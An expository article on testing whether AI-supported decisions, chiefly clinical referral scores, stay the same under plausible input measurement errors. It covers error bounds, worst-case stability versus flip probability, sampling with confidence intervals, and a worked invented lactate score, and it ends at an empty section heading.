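# Testing whether an AI-supported decision survives small errors in its inputs, and finding which inputs would change it

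## What it means for a decision to be stable

A decision made with the help of an AI system is stable when small errors in the system's inputs would not have changed it. Inputs such as a blood test, a declared income, a sensor reading or a typed description of symptoms are not exact. A laboratory that measures the same blood sample twice will usually get two slightly different numbers. The difference is harmless if both numbers lead to the same decision. But if one leads to a specialist referral and the other to sending the patient home, the decision depends partly on measurement error, and anyone relying on it has good reason to want to know that.

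Machine learning researchers mostly study this problem under the name of robustness, which also covers performance on unfamiliar data and resistance to deliberate attack. Stability is a narrower term, which the international standard ISO/IEC (2023) defines for neural networks as the extent to which the output remains the same when the inputs change. The draft of a companion standard on statistical methods, ISO/IEC (2025), refers to invariant output under *specified* perturbations. No useful system gives the same output under every change, so a claim of stability means little until someone specifies which changes it covers.

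A decision is stable if it stays the same across all the errors its inputs could contain. If it doesn't, a separate question is which inputs change it. *A bi-directional adversarial explainability for decision support* (Goldberg, Pinsky and Galitsky, 2021) describes a decision-support system designed to address both questions. In one example, a physician diagnoses flu in a patient with a temperature of 100.6 °F, a strong headache and strong chest discomfort, and the system's model agrees. But "strong" is a judgement, and another physician might have written "moderate". If the headache, chest discomfort and sore throat each shift by one grade, the model's diagnosis changes to a cold. The system then finds the symptom whose possible error most threatens the diagnosis and shows it to the physician again. The physician then knows to be careful with the diagnosis and which symptom to re-examine.

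### A score that can be checked by hand

A decision rule is the function that turns inputs into a decision. Many rules compute a number, the score, and compare it with a fixed cut-off, the threshold. The following score is made up for illustration and is not for use on patients.

z = 0.03(age − 60) + 0.8(lactate − 2.0) + 0.02(heart rate − 90) − 0.03(systolic pressure − 110)

The rule refers the patient if z is at least 0.5. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading. Pressure has a minus sign because low pressure is the concern here. The patient is 70 years old, with a lactate of 2.3, a heart rate of 98 and a pressure of 108.

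| Input | Recorded value | Calculation | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 | 0.03 × 10 | 0.30 |
| Lactate | 2.3 | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Heart rate | 98 | 0.02 × 8 | 0.16 |
| Systolic pressure | 108 | −0.03 × (−2) | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.76 |

The score is z = 0.76, so the patient is referred under the rule. The margin is the distance from the score to the threshold, here 0.76 − 0.5 = 0.26.

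A perturbation is a change to one or more inputs while the model stays fixed. If the true lactate was 2.1 instead of 2.3, the score falls to 0.60 and the referral stands. If it was 1.9, the score falls to 0.44 and the rule no longer refers, a change of decision called a flip.

Whether a margin of 0.26 is large or small depends on how far the errors, taken together, can move the score. A lactate of 2.1 leaves the referral in place, as just shown, and so does a pressure of 112 with everything else as recorded (z = 0.64). The two changes together lower z to 0.48, which flips the decision. Someone who tested the inputs one at a time with changes of this size would have wrongly concluded that the decision was safe.

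### A guarantee or a rate

"Stable within the error bounds" can mean two different things, and it helps to write both out. Let x be the recorded inputs and f(x) the decision. For each input i, the error bound eᵢ is the largest amount by which that input is assumed to be wrong (setting these amounts takes evidence about each instrument and each form, and some judgement). The perturbation set S(x) holds every input that the bounds allow:

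S(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ eᵢ for every i }

Worst-case stability is the property that no input in this set flips the decision:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

A single counterexample, however unlikely, disproves the claim that a decision is stable, and no number of successful trials can prove it, at least where the inputs are continuous. In an earlier draft of their standard, ISO/IEC (2022) stated that a stability criterion applies to every input in a stated domain, not just a set of examples from it. The published version keeps the corresponding distinction between statistical analysis, which can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, and some kind of formal analysis, which is required to prove it.

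Flip probability replaces "every" with "how often". It needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution p(δ) over the errors δ:

P(flip) = Pr[ f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ] = ∫ L(x, δ) p(δ) dδ

where L equals 1 if the error δ flips the decision and 0 if it does not. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, work with this quantity for individual predictions. They let the distribution differ from case to case, since a temperature sensor may be noisier on hot days than on cold ones. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the complement, the probability that the output stays the same, for random perturbations within a fixed distance of the input.

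A decision can have a low flip probability and still fail worst-case stability. Suppose the patient's true lactate is equally likely to be 1.9, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5 or 2.7 and the other three inputs are exact. Only 1.9 flips the decision, so the flip probability is 1 in 5, and worst-case stability over those five values fails. If 1.9 were a thousand times less likely, the flip probability would be close to zero, but worst-case stability would still fail. A decision that is worst-case stable within given bounds can also have a flip probability above zero, because stability guarantees no flips only if the errors stay within those bounds. Under a bell-shaped error distribution, whose tails extend past any finite bound, such a decision can still flip occasionally.

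Neither the margin nor the distance to the nearest flip can therefore replace the flip probability. Scher and Trügler give the example of two data points with the same uncertainty, one much closer than the other to the boundary where the decision changes. Their flip probabilities are equal because the nearer point can cross the boundary in only a few directions, while the farther one can cross in many. A linear score like the invented one has a straight boundary, so this problem does not arise, though the direction of the likely errors still matters.

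Whether a user needs a worst-case guarantee or a probability depends on the setting. Zhao ties the worst case to malicious settings, where an attacker searches for the one bad input, however rare it is. In benign settings, Zhao considers the worst case often unnecessary because it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level. That seems right for a hospital that wants to know how many of next year's referrals will depend on noise. It fits less well when one person contests one decision. Scher and Trügler imagine an insurer whose model rejects an applicant, and who wants to show that slightly different inputs would have led to the same refusal. They propose to support this with a probability, but the insurer's claim is a guarantee. If the probability were 98%, the applicant might reasonably ask about the remaining 2%.

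### Decisions that change while the inputs stay the same

The discussion so far has held the model fixed and varied the inputs. Decisions also change for reasons unrelated to the inputs, and a test that doesn't separate the two kinds of change will lead to wrong conclusions about the cause.

One such reason is retraining. Hospitals and vendors periodically refit their models, and a refitted model may treat the same patient differently. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, warned that models built on small datasets give unstable risk estimates. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, asked how much instability remains when even the data stay the same. They trained each of several models 100 times and compared the resulting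 decisions on 10,000 test cases. In one arm, they drew fresh training data for every run. In the other, they kept the data and changed only the random seed, which sets a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Their flip rate, which differs from the flip probability defined above, is the share of all pairs of runs that disagree about a patient. If 4 runs out of 100 disagree with the rest, the rate is about 8%, and it cannot go much above 50%.

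On simulated patients whose true risk lay close to the threshold, changing only the random seed made 6% to 10% of pairs of neural networks disagree when the training set held 500 records. Using ten times as much data did not fix this, since the range with 5,000 records was 5% to 11%. Logistic regression (a weighted sum much like the invented score, converted into a probability) had a disagreement rate of exactly zero when fitted with a deterministic procedure. With fresh training data of 500 records, the rates near the threshold rose to between 28% and 40% across all the models. Average accuracy in that same condition was between 72.4% and 73.8% for every model, so the usual summary figures did not reveal these disagreements.

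Miller and Blume's tables suggest that the random fitting procedure causes at least as much of the disagreement as the flexibility of neural networks, to which they attribute much of it. When they fitted plain logistic regression, with its six parameters, by a randomised procedure on 5,000 records, 10% to 13% of pairs disagreed near the threshold, more than for either neural network.

The margin matters here just as it does for input errors. Miller and Blume repeated the exercise on records from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart-attack treatments, predicting death within 30 days with a threshold near 7%. The networks' estimates for high-risk patients varied widely from run to run, but they were so far above the threshold that much of the variation did not change the decision.

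Choosing a different type of model has a similar effect. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five types to the same 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. Three of them were equally good at ranking patients with a clot above patients without one. For patient 195, those three gave risks of 0.028, 0.012 and 0.011, against a threshold of 0.02. For another patient, the five estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.37, but all were above the threshold, so the decision was the same. The disagreement over patient 195 is a little less alarming than it looks, because the model that gave 0.028 put every patient above the threshold, which made it badly suited to that cut-off even though it ranked patients well.

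The third source is chance when the system runs. Some systems, especially language models, generate their output partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers on different runs. A tester has to measure or switch off that variation before attributing a different answer to a change in wording. The right remedy depends on which of the three sources caused the flip. For example, repeating the blood test may settle a flip caused by an error in the lactate value, but it won't help with one caused by last month's retraining.

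### Stable and wrong, or unstable and right

A rule that refers every patient is useless, yet it has perfect worst-case stability and a flip probability of zero, because no perturbation can change its decision. Stability describes how a decision depends on its inputs, not whether it is good for the patient. Scher and Trügler deliberately leave that second question out of their measure, partly because in many applications it is hard to tell whether a given prediction is correct.

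Real models can be consistently wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five small language models on medical exam questions, with each question worded in five different ways. Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters, was the most consistent, but on 77 of 200 questions from one exam it gave the same wrong answer all five times. Much larger models will get more of these questions right, but whatever a model's size, agreement across wordings is no evidence of truth if the cause of the error is present in every wording.

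It is also a mistake to treat every flip as a defect. Notes in the 2022 ISO/IEC draft distinguish stability, which means not responding to a change in the input when the change is noise, from sensitivity, which means responding when the change is informative. A system needs both, and there is now fair evidence that language models are not sensitive enough. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of cases in which one altered fact about the patient decides whether a drug-safety rule applies. One rule, for example, calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol in older patients whose kidney function falls below 30 millilitres per minute. A patient at 52 needs no reduction under this rule, yet one model noted the 52, concluded that no listed drug needed adjusting, and then recommended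 the reduction anyway.

Across 28 models, accuracy averaged 57.7% on questions where the rule began to apply and 37.1% on questions where it stopped applying. Of the wrong answers to the second kind, 85.6% mentioned the altered fact, and 69.8% still kept the old choice of drug. In *CLIR-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about patients' measurements over time, researchers edited the evidence so that the correct answer changed. The models' answers changed in under 1.2% of cases, so models like these would appear stable on a test that counted only changed answers.

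The error bounds separate the two kinds of change. A change in the kidney value from 52 to 25 is far larger than any plausible measurement error, so it ought to change the decision. Within the bounds, the measurements cannot distinguish the recorded value from nearby ones, so if the decision flips there, they are too coarse to settle it. A flip does not necessarily mean the rule is faulty, since any rule with a threshold will have some patients close to it. If the patient's lactate really was 1.9, the invented rule works as intended by not referring them.

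### The order of work

To test a particular decision, the tester first sets bounds on the input errors, because every later result depends on them. The tester then draws many inputs from the assumed error distribution and counts how many flip the decision. This sampling takes little compute, estimates the flip probability and may find a flip straight away. If it doesn't, a directed search for the nearest input that changes the decision can reach rare combinations that random draws miss. A proof that no flip exists is worth attempting only if the search also finds none, since one known flip rules it out. The attempt can end in a proof, a counterexample or, as ISO/IEC allow, an inconclusive result. If there is a flip, the tester identifies the inputs responsible. The final report gives the decision, the bounds, the result and any inputs that should be measured again.

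## Deciding how wrong each input could be

An error bound should reflect how a value got into the record. The invented patient's age comes from a date of birth, so its bound is zero. The lactate comes from an analyser, and the heart rate and blood pressure come from a monitor at one moment. In a loan decision, the income may be whatever the applicant typed into a form. These sources go wrong in different ways and by different amounts, so the tester has to set each input's bound separately.

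### Instruments

Researchers usually test an instrument by comparing its readings with those of a more trusted method on the same patients. They have often done this for continuous glucose monitors, wearable sensors that estimate blood sugar every few minutes. They usually summarize the error as the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), the average size of the gap between sensor and reference as a percentage of the reference. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Intermittent Scanning and Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems*, the MARD of two sensors was 10.8% overall. It was 13.9% when blood sugar was below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and 7.7% when it was above 250 mg/dL. It was 13.6% on the first day of wear and 10.4% later.

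The MARD of 10.8% is an average, so it can't serve as the error bound. If the errors are bell-shaped and centred on zero, about four readings in ten are off by more than the MARD, and an interval that holds 95% of the errors is about ±27%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a more useful approach in *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), setting the share of readings that must fall within given distances of the blood value. Manufacturers have to demonstrate each share with 95% confidence.

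| Sensor reading | Narrow band | Share required | Wide band | Share required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | ±15 mg/dL | over 85% | ±40 mg/dL | over 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | ±15% | over 70% | ±40% | over 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | ±15% | over 80% | ±40% | over 99% |

Suppose a sensor that only just meets these rules shows 120. With the narrow band, the true value is between 104 and 141, but up to three readings in ten may fall outside that band. With the wide band, fewer than one in a hundred do, but the true value could be anywhere from 86 to 200, and few treatment decisions would stay the same across that whole range. (The ranges are lopsided because the percentages refer to the blood value, not the reading.) A tester who picks a bound is therefore also picking what share of readings it covers, and a worst-case guarantee applies only to those readings.

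Instruments can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Pemberton, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *International clinical opinion on transparency, standardisation, and calibration alignment*, point out that manufacturers calibrate glucose sensors against different kinds of blood. In people with type 1 diabetes, glucose levels in fingertip blood and vein blood differ by around 10% on average, and by around 30% when glucose is rising quickly after a meal. So some sensors read high and others low, and a second reading from the same sensor does not correct this.

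Handheld lactate meters can be biased enough to change the decision in the invented case. *Capillary and venous lactate measurements with a handheld device* compared one with a blood-gas analyser in 160 emergency patients. On blood from a vein, the handheld device read 0.9 mmol/L too high on average, and 95% of the differences lay between −0.1 and +1.9. If the patient's lactate reading of 2.3 had come from that device, correcting for the average bias alone would lower it to 1.4 and the score to 0.04, below the threshold of 0.5. The tester should subtract a known bias first and then set a bound on the remaining error.

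The size of the error may also depend on the value being measured. Meixner, Matzka and colleagues (2026) found this for another handheld meter in *Validation of a novel handheld lactate analyzer reveals concentration-dependent bias*, using 231 paired samples from people exercising. In *Comparison of point‐of‐care and central laboratory analyzers for blood gas and lactate*, two analysers disagreed most above 8 mmol/L. A bound for a lactate of 2.3 should come from samples near 2.3, because a figure averaged over the whole range will probably be too wide at 2.3 and too narrow for the sickest patients.

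### Rounding, delay, gaps, self-report and codes

Rounding error is the easiest to bound because it is at most half the rounding unit. If a nurse records blood pressure to the nearest 10 mmHg, rounding can add as much as 5 mmHg to the cuff's own error.

A reading can also be accurate when taken but wrong by the time the model uses it. The bound is then the fastest plausible rate of change multiplied by the age of the reading. Pemberton and colleagues recommend testing glucose sensors while blood sugar changes by an average of 1.0 to 1.2 mg/dL a minute. At 1.2 mg/dL a minute, a ten-minute-old reading is off by 12 mg/dL before any sensor error. In *Event Prediction Model Considering Time and Input Error Using Electronic Medical Records*, Sung, Hahn and colleagues (2021) simulated much longer delays for an intensive-care model. They replaced up to ten hours of data for two vital signs with the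 last known value, and the model ranked patients by risk almost as well as before. But that result is an average over a whole cohort, so it could easily hide a patient who deteriorated during those ten hours.

Many systems fill in missing values. *Managing Exercise-Related Glycemic Events in Type 1 Diabetes* (Ma, Coopergard and colleagues, 2025) used a sensor that reports every five minutes, and where three readings in a row were missing, it filled all three with the last reading before the gap. Sung and colleagues filled in a normal value when they had no earlier one to repeat. The instrument's accuracy is irrelevant to a filled-in value, because no instrument produced it. The bound on its error has to cover whatever the true value could have been. For an unmeasured lactate, that is most of the range seen in similarly ill patients.

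Self-reported inputs come with no stated margin of error. Participants in the study by Ma and colleagues reported their own exercise intensity and their latest HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over some months, and for most of them that test was up to a year old. The best way to set a bound is to measure how far a sample of answers differs from records. For graded answers such as "strong" or "moderate", one grade either way is a reasonable start, as in the flu example.

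For a category, the bound is a list of the codes that could be the true one. *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), a framework from the model-risk group at the bank Wells Fargo, treats two categories as close when people in them have similar average outcomes. This measure is meant as a fallback for when nobody has expert knowledge of which categories are alike. It seems wrong for data-entry errors, because a clerk is more likely to confuse two codes that are next to each other on a menu, whatever their outcomes.

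An error bound of zero also needs evidence. *Stability of Differential Stochastic Variational Inequalities with History-Dependent Responses and Transfer Learning* (2026) leaves the features from medical records unchanged in its noise tests because they are static. But a wrong diagnosis code can stay in a record for years. Zero is appropriate when someone has verified the value, or when the organisation set it itself, as a bank does with a customer's credit limit.

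### The bounds for the invented patient

The invented case uses the following bounds, which assume a lactate analyser far more precise than the handheld device above. The largest possible fall in a linear score is Σ |wᵢ| eᵢ, the sum of each weight's absolute value times the bound for that input.

| Input | Recorded value | Error bound | Largest fall in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 | 0 | 0.03 × 0 = 0 |
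| Lactate | 2.3 | ±0.2 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Heart rate | 98 | ±4 | 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 |
| Systolic pressure | 108 | ±5 | 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 |
| Total | | | 0.39 |

The margin is 0.26, and errors within the bounds can together move the score by more than that. With a lactate of 2.1, a heart rate of 94 and a pressure of 113, the score is 0.37 and the rule no longer refers the patient, so the decision is not worst-case stable. An error within the bounds in only one input would not change the decision, because the largest effect any input has alone is 0.16.

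### Bounds taken from the spread of the data

Many published tests scale each perturbation to how much the feature varies between records, without working out how wrong its value could be. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, perturbs nine measurements of network traffic by amounts scaled to 1% of their interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values, and repeats the test at 0.5% and 2%. Tolay is testing whether explanations of a prediction stay the same, and discards any perturbation that changes the prediction, so the 1% scale was not designed for finding input errors that would change a decision.

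Prakash R and colleagues express the size of a perturbation, which they call the budget, as a percentage of each feature's standard deviation. They perturb every record many times, compute the typical change in the model's output for each record, and average these changes over all records to get an index. They then look for the kinds of record where the output changes most. In their main example, on credit-card customers in Taiwan, the budget for numeric features is 5% and they perturb each record 100 times. They consider the index more useful for comparing models than for judging one model alone.

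Spread-based bounds reflect how much people differ, which has little to do with how wrong their records are. Credit limits vary widely between customers, so a budget of 5% changes them by a fair amount, even though the bank knows each one exactly. A spread-based test can support the claim that one model's output moves less than another's under the same small disturbance, but not that a particular applicant would have received the same decision if the records had been exact.

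Bounds from measurement studies can support a claim of that kind if the study used a similar device on similar people. Ma and colleagues added noise to glucose readings at MARD levels of 4% to 16%, and cited a study that found up to 15% during exercise. *Robustness of Transformer-Based Fluence Map Prediction Under Clinically Realistic Perturbations* (2026), on radiotherapy planning, tests shifts of 3–5 mm and rotations of 2–5° because errors of about that size remain after staff have positioned a patient. A reader can dispute these numbers by citing other measurements, but it is hard to see what would count as evidence for or against a bound of 1% of an interquartile range.

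Applying one percentage to every input causes a similar problem. Suppose a tester allows each recorded value in the invented score to be wrong by 2%. The largest fall in the score is then 0.18, which is less than the margin, so the decision passes. But 2% of the lactate is only 0.046, less than a quarter of the analyser's guaranteed accuracy of ±0.2. At 3%, the largest fall is 0.27 and the decision fails, but only because the tester has allowed age to be wrong by 2.1 years. With age held at its exact value, the fall would be 0.21 and the decision would pass. The decision should fail, so the test gives the wrong result at 2%, and gives the right one at 3% only because it allows for an error in age.

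### Which errors can occur together

The total of 0.39 assumes that all three errors reach their limits at once, each in the direction that lowers the score. The perturbation set allows this because it is a box, in which each input moves within its own interval regardless of the others. That is the safe choice when nothing is known about how the errors combine. If they have separate causes, though, the corners of the box may be very unlikely, and an ellipsoid leaves them out:

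(lactate error / 0.2)² + (heart-rate error / 4)² + (pressure error / 5)² ≤ 1

Each error can still reach its bound, but only when the other two are zero. For a linear score, the largest fall over the ellipsoid is the square root of the summed squares, √(0.16² + 0.08² + 0.15²) = 0.23, which is less than the margin of 0.26. The decision is therefore stable over the ellipsoid but not over the box, even though the three bounds are the same. The combination of a lactate of 2.1 and a pressure of 112, which flipped the decision earlier, is inside the box but outside the ellipsoid. Because the choice of shape can change the result, a report of stability is incomplete without it.

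A tilted ellipsoid can represent correlated errors. If heart rate and pressure tend to read too high together, their effects on this score partly cancel, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces the largest fall to 0.21. If one tends to read high when the other reads low, the effects add, and a correlation of −0.6 increases the largest fall to just over 0.26, which is enough to change the decision.

The test should use the correlation between the inputs' errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between the features themselves. Prakash R and colleagues use the correlation between features so that perturbed customers still resemble real ones. On the Taiwanese data, this raised their index of movement for the linear model from 0.378 to 0.422, because related features moved in the same direction. But a customer's bills in May and June are similar because debts carry over, and a mistake in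 one doesn't necessarily come with a mistake in the other.

Errors are correlated when they share a cause, such as the calibration of one hospital's equipment. *A Trust-Network-Based Federated Learning Framework for Multi-Center Aging Clock Prediction* (2026) simulates this by giving all samples from a centre the same shift, about 35% of each feature's standard deviation, and adding independent noise of about 12% to each sample. Both percentages are based on the data's spread, with all the problems that brings, but separating shared errors from individual ones is worth copying.

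Typing errors and wrong codes are rare but can be large, so it makes more sense to limit how many inputs are wrong at once. With the bounds above and at most one wrong input, the score falls by no more than 0.16 and the referral stands. With two, it can fall by 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.31, which changes the decision. Real typing errors would need much wider bounds, since a misplaced decimal point turns a lactate of 0.23 into 2.3. Prakash R and colleagues apply a softer limit to categorical features, requiring the total distance between old and new values to stay within a budget. They scale the distances so that the two most different values of any feature are 1 apart. With their three categorical features and a budget of 20%, the total may not exceed 0.6, so a two-valued feature such as sex can never change.

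Whatever the shape, the tester should remove values and combinations that cannot be true. The handheld meter's limits for fingertip blood (−0.9 to +2.5) would allow a recorded lactate of 2.3 to stand for a true value of −0.2, which is impossible. Features computed from other features have to be recomputed when those change. Ma and colleagues give their models the mean, minimum and maximum of the same glucose readings, so changing only the mean could put it above the maximum. For categories, Prakash R and colleagues allow only combinations that occur in the training data. This rules out contradictions, such as a day marked as both Sunday and not Sunday, but it also rules out real people with rare combinations, and leaving them out can make a decision look more stable than it is.

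### When no bound can be defended

When there is no measurement study and nobody has checked the self-reports, any bound on the error would be a guess. Info-gap decision theory is a method for uncertainty too severe to describe with probabilities. The analyst calculates how large an error the decision survives, instead of fixing a bound and testing the decision against it.

Ben-Haim and Dacso (2024), in *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, consider a medical test that is right for 90% of people with a disease and 90% of people without it. The chance that someone with a positive result has the disease depends on how common the disease is. Their best estimate is that 15% of people have it, which makes that chance 61%. They put the error in the 15% at 5 percentage points, but treat this as a rough scale and not an upper limit. They therefore consider ranges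 of 15 ± 5h and look for the largest h at which the result is still acceptable. This h is zero for someone who can tolerate no error in the 61%, and about 2 for someone who can tolerate an error of 30 percentage points. When h is 2, the disease might affect only 5% of people, which would lower the chance to 32%.

For the invented score, each input can vary from its recorded value by plus or minus h times its stated bound, and the score can fall by at most 0.39h. That fall equals the margin of 0.26 when h = 0.26/0.39, or two thirds. The referral therefore does not change under any combination of errors up to about ±0.13 in lactate, ±2.7 in heart rate and ±3.3 in pressure.

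The stated bounds no longer have to be true upper limits, but their proportions still matter, so someone still has to judge which inputs are less reliable. If all three bounds were twice as large, h would be one third and the decision would survive the same errors as before. If only the lactate bound doubled, to ±0.4, h would fall to 0.26/0.55, about 47%.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, also reverse the question, but for a whole dataset. They look for the smallest change to the data that makes a model's average error reach a chosen level. They penalize changes to features, and an infinite penalty keeps a feature fixed, much like a bound of zero.

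The info-gap figure does not measure how likely an error is. An error of 0.13 in lactate may be rare with one analyser and routine with another, but the figure is two thirds in both cases. The ranges are also centred on the recorded value, which may be far from the true value if the device is biased. Ben-Haim and Dacso would reply that the method is meant for situations where no probability distribution is available. Any probability would then rest on an invented distribution and look more informative than it was.

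This is a good reason not to report a probability, but "two thirds" still isn't meaningful by itself. Converting it into units helps. A clinician who has no error distribution for an analyser may still know that two samples from the same patient often differ by 0.2, and can then see that a decision surviving errors of ±0.13 is not very reassuring.

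## Estimating the chance of a flip by sampling

A tester who has good evidence about how the input errors are distributed can estimate the flip probability by simulation. Scher and Trügler describe three steps: writing a function that produces random errors of the expected kind, drawing many errors from it, and counting how often the model's decision differs from the original. This works for any model the tester can run again, whatever is inside it.

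For a numeric input, the function might draw from a uniform or bell-shaped distribution. For a category, it needs a table giving the probability that each recorded code should have been each of the others. Scher and Trügler suggest a symmetric table, which seems too restrictive. If clerks often leave a form's default code in place, many other codes will be wrongly recorded as the default, but few true defaults will be recorded as anything else.

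Suppose the errors in the invented case are independent and uniform within their bounds, so that every lactate between 2.1 and 2.5, for example, is equally likely. One draw might be a lactate of 2.15, a heart rate of 96 and a pressure of 112, which gives a score of 0.48 and flips the decision. Another might be 2.35, 101 and 106, which gives a score of 0.92 and leaves the decision unchanged.

This score is simple enough that we can calculate the chance of a flip exactly. Errors within the bounds can lower the score by at most 0.39, and the decision flips only if the score falls by more than 0.26, so the fall must be within 0.13 of the maximum. The combinations of errors that cause a flip fill a small pyramid in one corner of the box of possible errors. If each error is measured by its effect on the score, the pyramid has a volume of 0.13³/6 and the box has sides of 0.32, 0.16 and 0.30.

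P(flip) = (0.13³/6) / (0.32 × 0.16 × 0.30) ≈ 0.024

The referral fails the worst-case test, but its flip probability is only about 2.4%, or 1 in 42.

### How many draws are enough

A tester who ran only 100 draws on this patient would see no flip about 9% of the time (0.976 to the power of 100) and might wrongly conclude that none was possible. It takes 125 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip.

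The tester should therefore report a confidence interval with the count. The Clopper-Pearson interval is a common choice because it uses the exact binomial distribution instead of an approximation. Its upper limit is the flip probability at which a count this low or lower would have a chance of only 2.5%, and its lower limit is the one at which a count this high or higher would have that chance. These are some results that a test of the invented patient could produce:

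| Draws | Flips | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 1.6% to 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 238 | 2.4% | 2.1% to 2.7% |

Taking ten times as many draws makes the interval around the estimated chance of a flip roughly three times narrower. For a model that runs in a millisecond, 10,000 draws take ten seconds, so there is little reason to stop at 100.

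When no draw flips the decision, only the upper limit matters. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small drug trials in which no patient has a given side effect. If the true probability is π, the chance of seeing no event in n trials is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for π gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. For 300 draws the limit is 0.99%. The rule of three approximates it as 3/n, which here is 1%. (The Clopper-Pearson interval would give 1.2%, because it reserves half of its 5% for the lower end.)

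When no flips appear in n draws, 3/n is an upper limit on the flip probability, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that using 3/n as the frequency of a side effect never seen in trials can make the effect look more common than it is. A decision with no flips in 300 draws may have a flip probability of 1%, or of zero.

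### What the interval leaves out

The confidence interval accounts only for random variation in the draws, not for error in the assumed distribution. For the invented patient, that distribution matters far more than the number of draws. If the errors are bell-shaped instead of uniform, the flip probability is 1.3% when each stated bound is two standard deviations (so that about 95% of errors fall inside it) and 13% when each bound is one standard deviation. The tester may have to guess which is meant if a data sheet gives only "±0.2".

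*Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026), on systems that change over time, objects that simulation requires the tester to pick one distribution, when another that fits the same known facts may give a higher probability. The alternative is to bound the probability over all distributions with, say, a given average and spread. For the invented patient, this can be done by hand with the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. If the errors are uncorrelated, average zero and have the same standard deviations as the uniform ones, the flip probability cannot exceed 21%, whatever the shape of their distributions. This limit is nine times the figure for uniform errors, and a clinician may find it too loose to be useful.

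An easier check is to repeat the test with larger and smaller errors. The info-gap calculation showed that the invented decision never flips with errors of up to two thirds of the stated bounds. With uniform errors at the full bounds, it flips 2.4% of the time. This rises to 11% at one and a half times the bounds and 18% at twice the bounds. Readers who think the stated bounds are too narrow can use the figures for wider ones. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose robustness curves for comparing neural networks within and between data sets. Their measure uses a network's mean squared error over a whole data set, so it can't replace a flip probability for one patient.

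### Equal distances, unequal probabilities

The distance from a case to its nearest counterfactual, which is the size of the smallest change that produces a different decision, cannot replace the flip probability. The two data points in the earlier example had different distances but equal flip probabilities. Scher and Trügler show that points with equal distances can also have different flip probabilities.

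One of their examples is a rule with two conditions that must both hold. Suppose one patient is one standard deviation above the first cut-off and far above the second, and another patient is one standard deviation above both. Both patients are equally far from their nearest counterfactual. With independent bell-shaped errors, the first patient's flip probability is 16%, while the second's is 29% because an error in either input can change the decision. Even with a straight boundary, two patients at equal distances can have different flip probabilities if one patient's likely errors run along the boundary and the other's run across it.

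Scher and Trügler then compared distance and flip probability on two trained models, using 10,000 draws per case. One was a small random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) that separated two classes in the Iris data, a set of flower measurements. The other was a neural network trained on the 32 numeric features of the Ionosphere data set. In both, the two measures ranked some cases differently. They also diverged for cases far from the boundary, where the flip probability is already close to zero and extra distance barely changes it. How well they agreed depended on the assumed size of the errors. Distance worked best as a substitute for flip probability at a particular error size, but that size is a property of the classifier, and the real errors need not match it.

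The errors in those two tests were made up for illustration. For a third test, Scher and Trügler used a neural network that predicts from ten weather variables whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria is below 10 km. The weather data set includes ten alternative versions of each hour's conditions, and the spread among them shows how uncertain the variables are and how their errors are correlated. The flip probability was close to zero for a large number of hours and never exceeded 50%. Distances to the boundary could not have shown either fact. However, with only ten versions to estimate the correlations among ten variables, at least one weighted combination of the variables always appears to have no error, so some of the flip probabilities may be too low.

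The Clopper-Pearson interval for a flip probability depends only on the number of draws and flips, so 10,000 draws give the same precision with 32 inputs as with three. Scher and Trügler consider their method suitable only when there are few inputs, because the number of draws needed to explore the whole region around a case grows enormously with each added input, but estimating a flip probability doesn't require exploring the whole region. Their results on the Ionosphere data were almost identical across 20 repetitions. Having many inputs does make it harder to describe how all the errors behave together and to find flips confined to a tiny part of the region.

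Tests of whole models often report only an average over many cases. An average flip probability of 2% could mean that every patient has a 2% chance of a flip, or that the decision is certain to flip for one patient in 50 and never flips for the rest. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for classifiers, therefore measures the average share of random perturbations that leave the decision unchanged, but also applies a tolerance to each input's flip probability. This second measure can show how many inputs exceed the tolerance.

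### Rare flips

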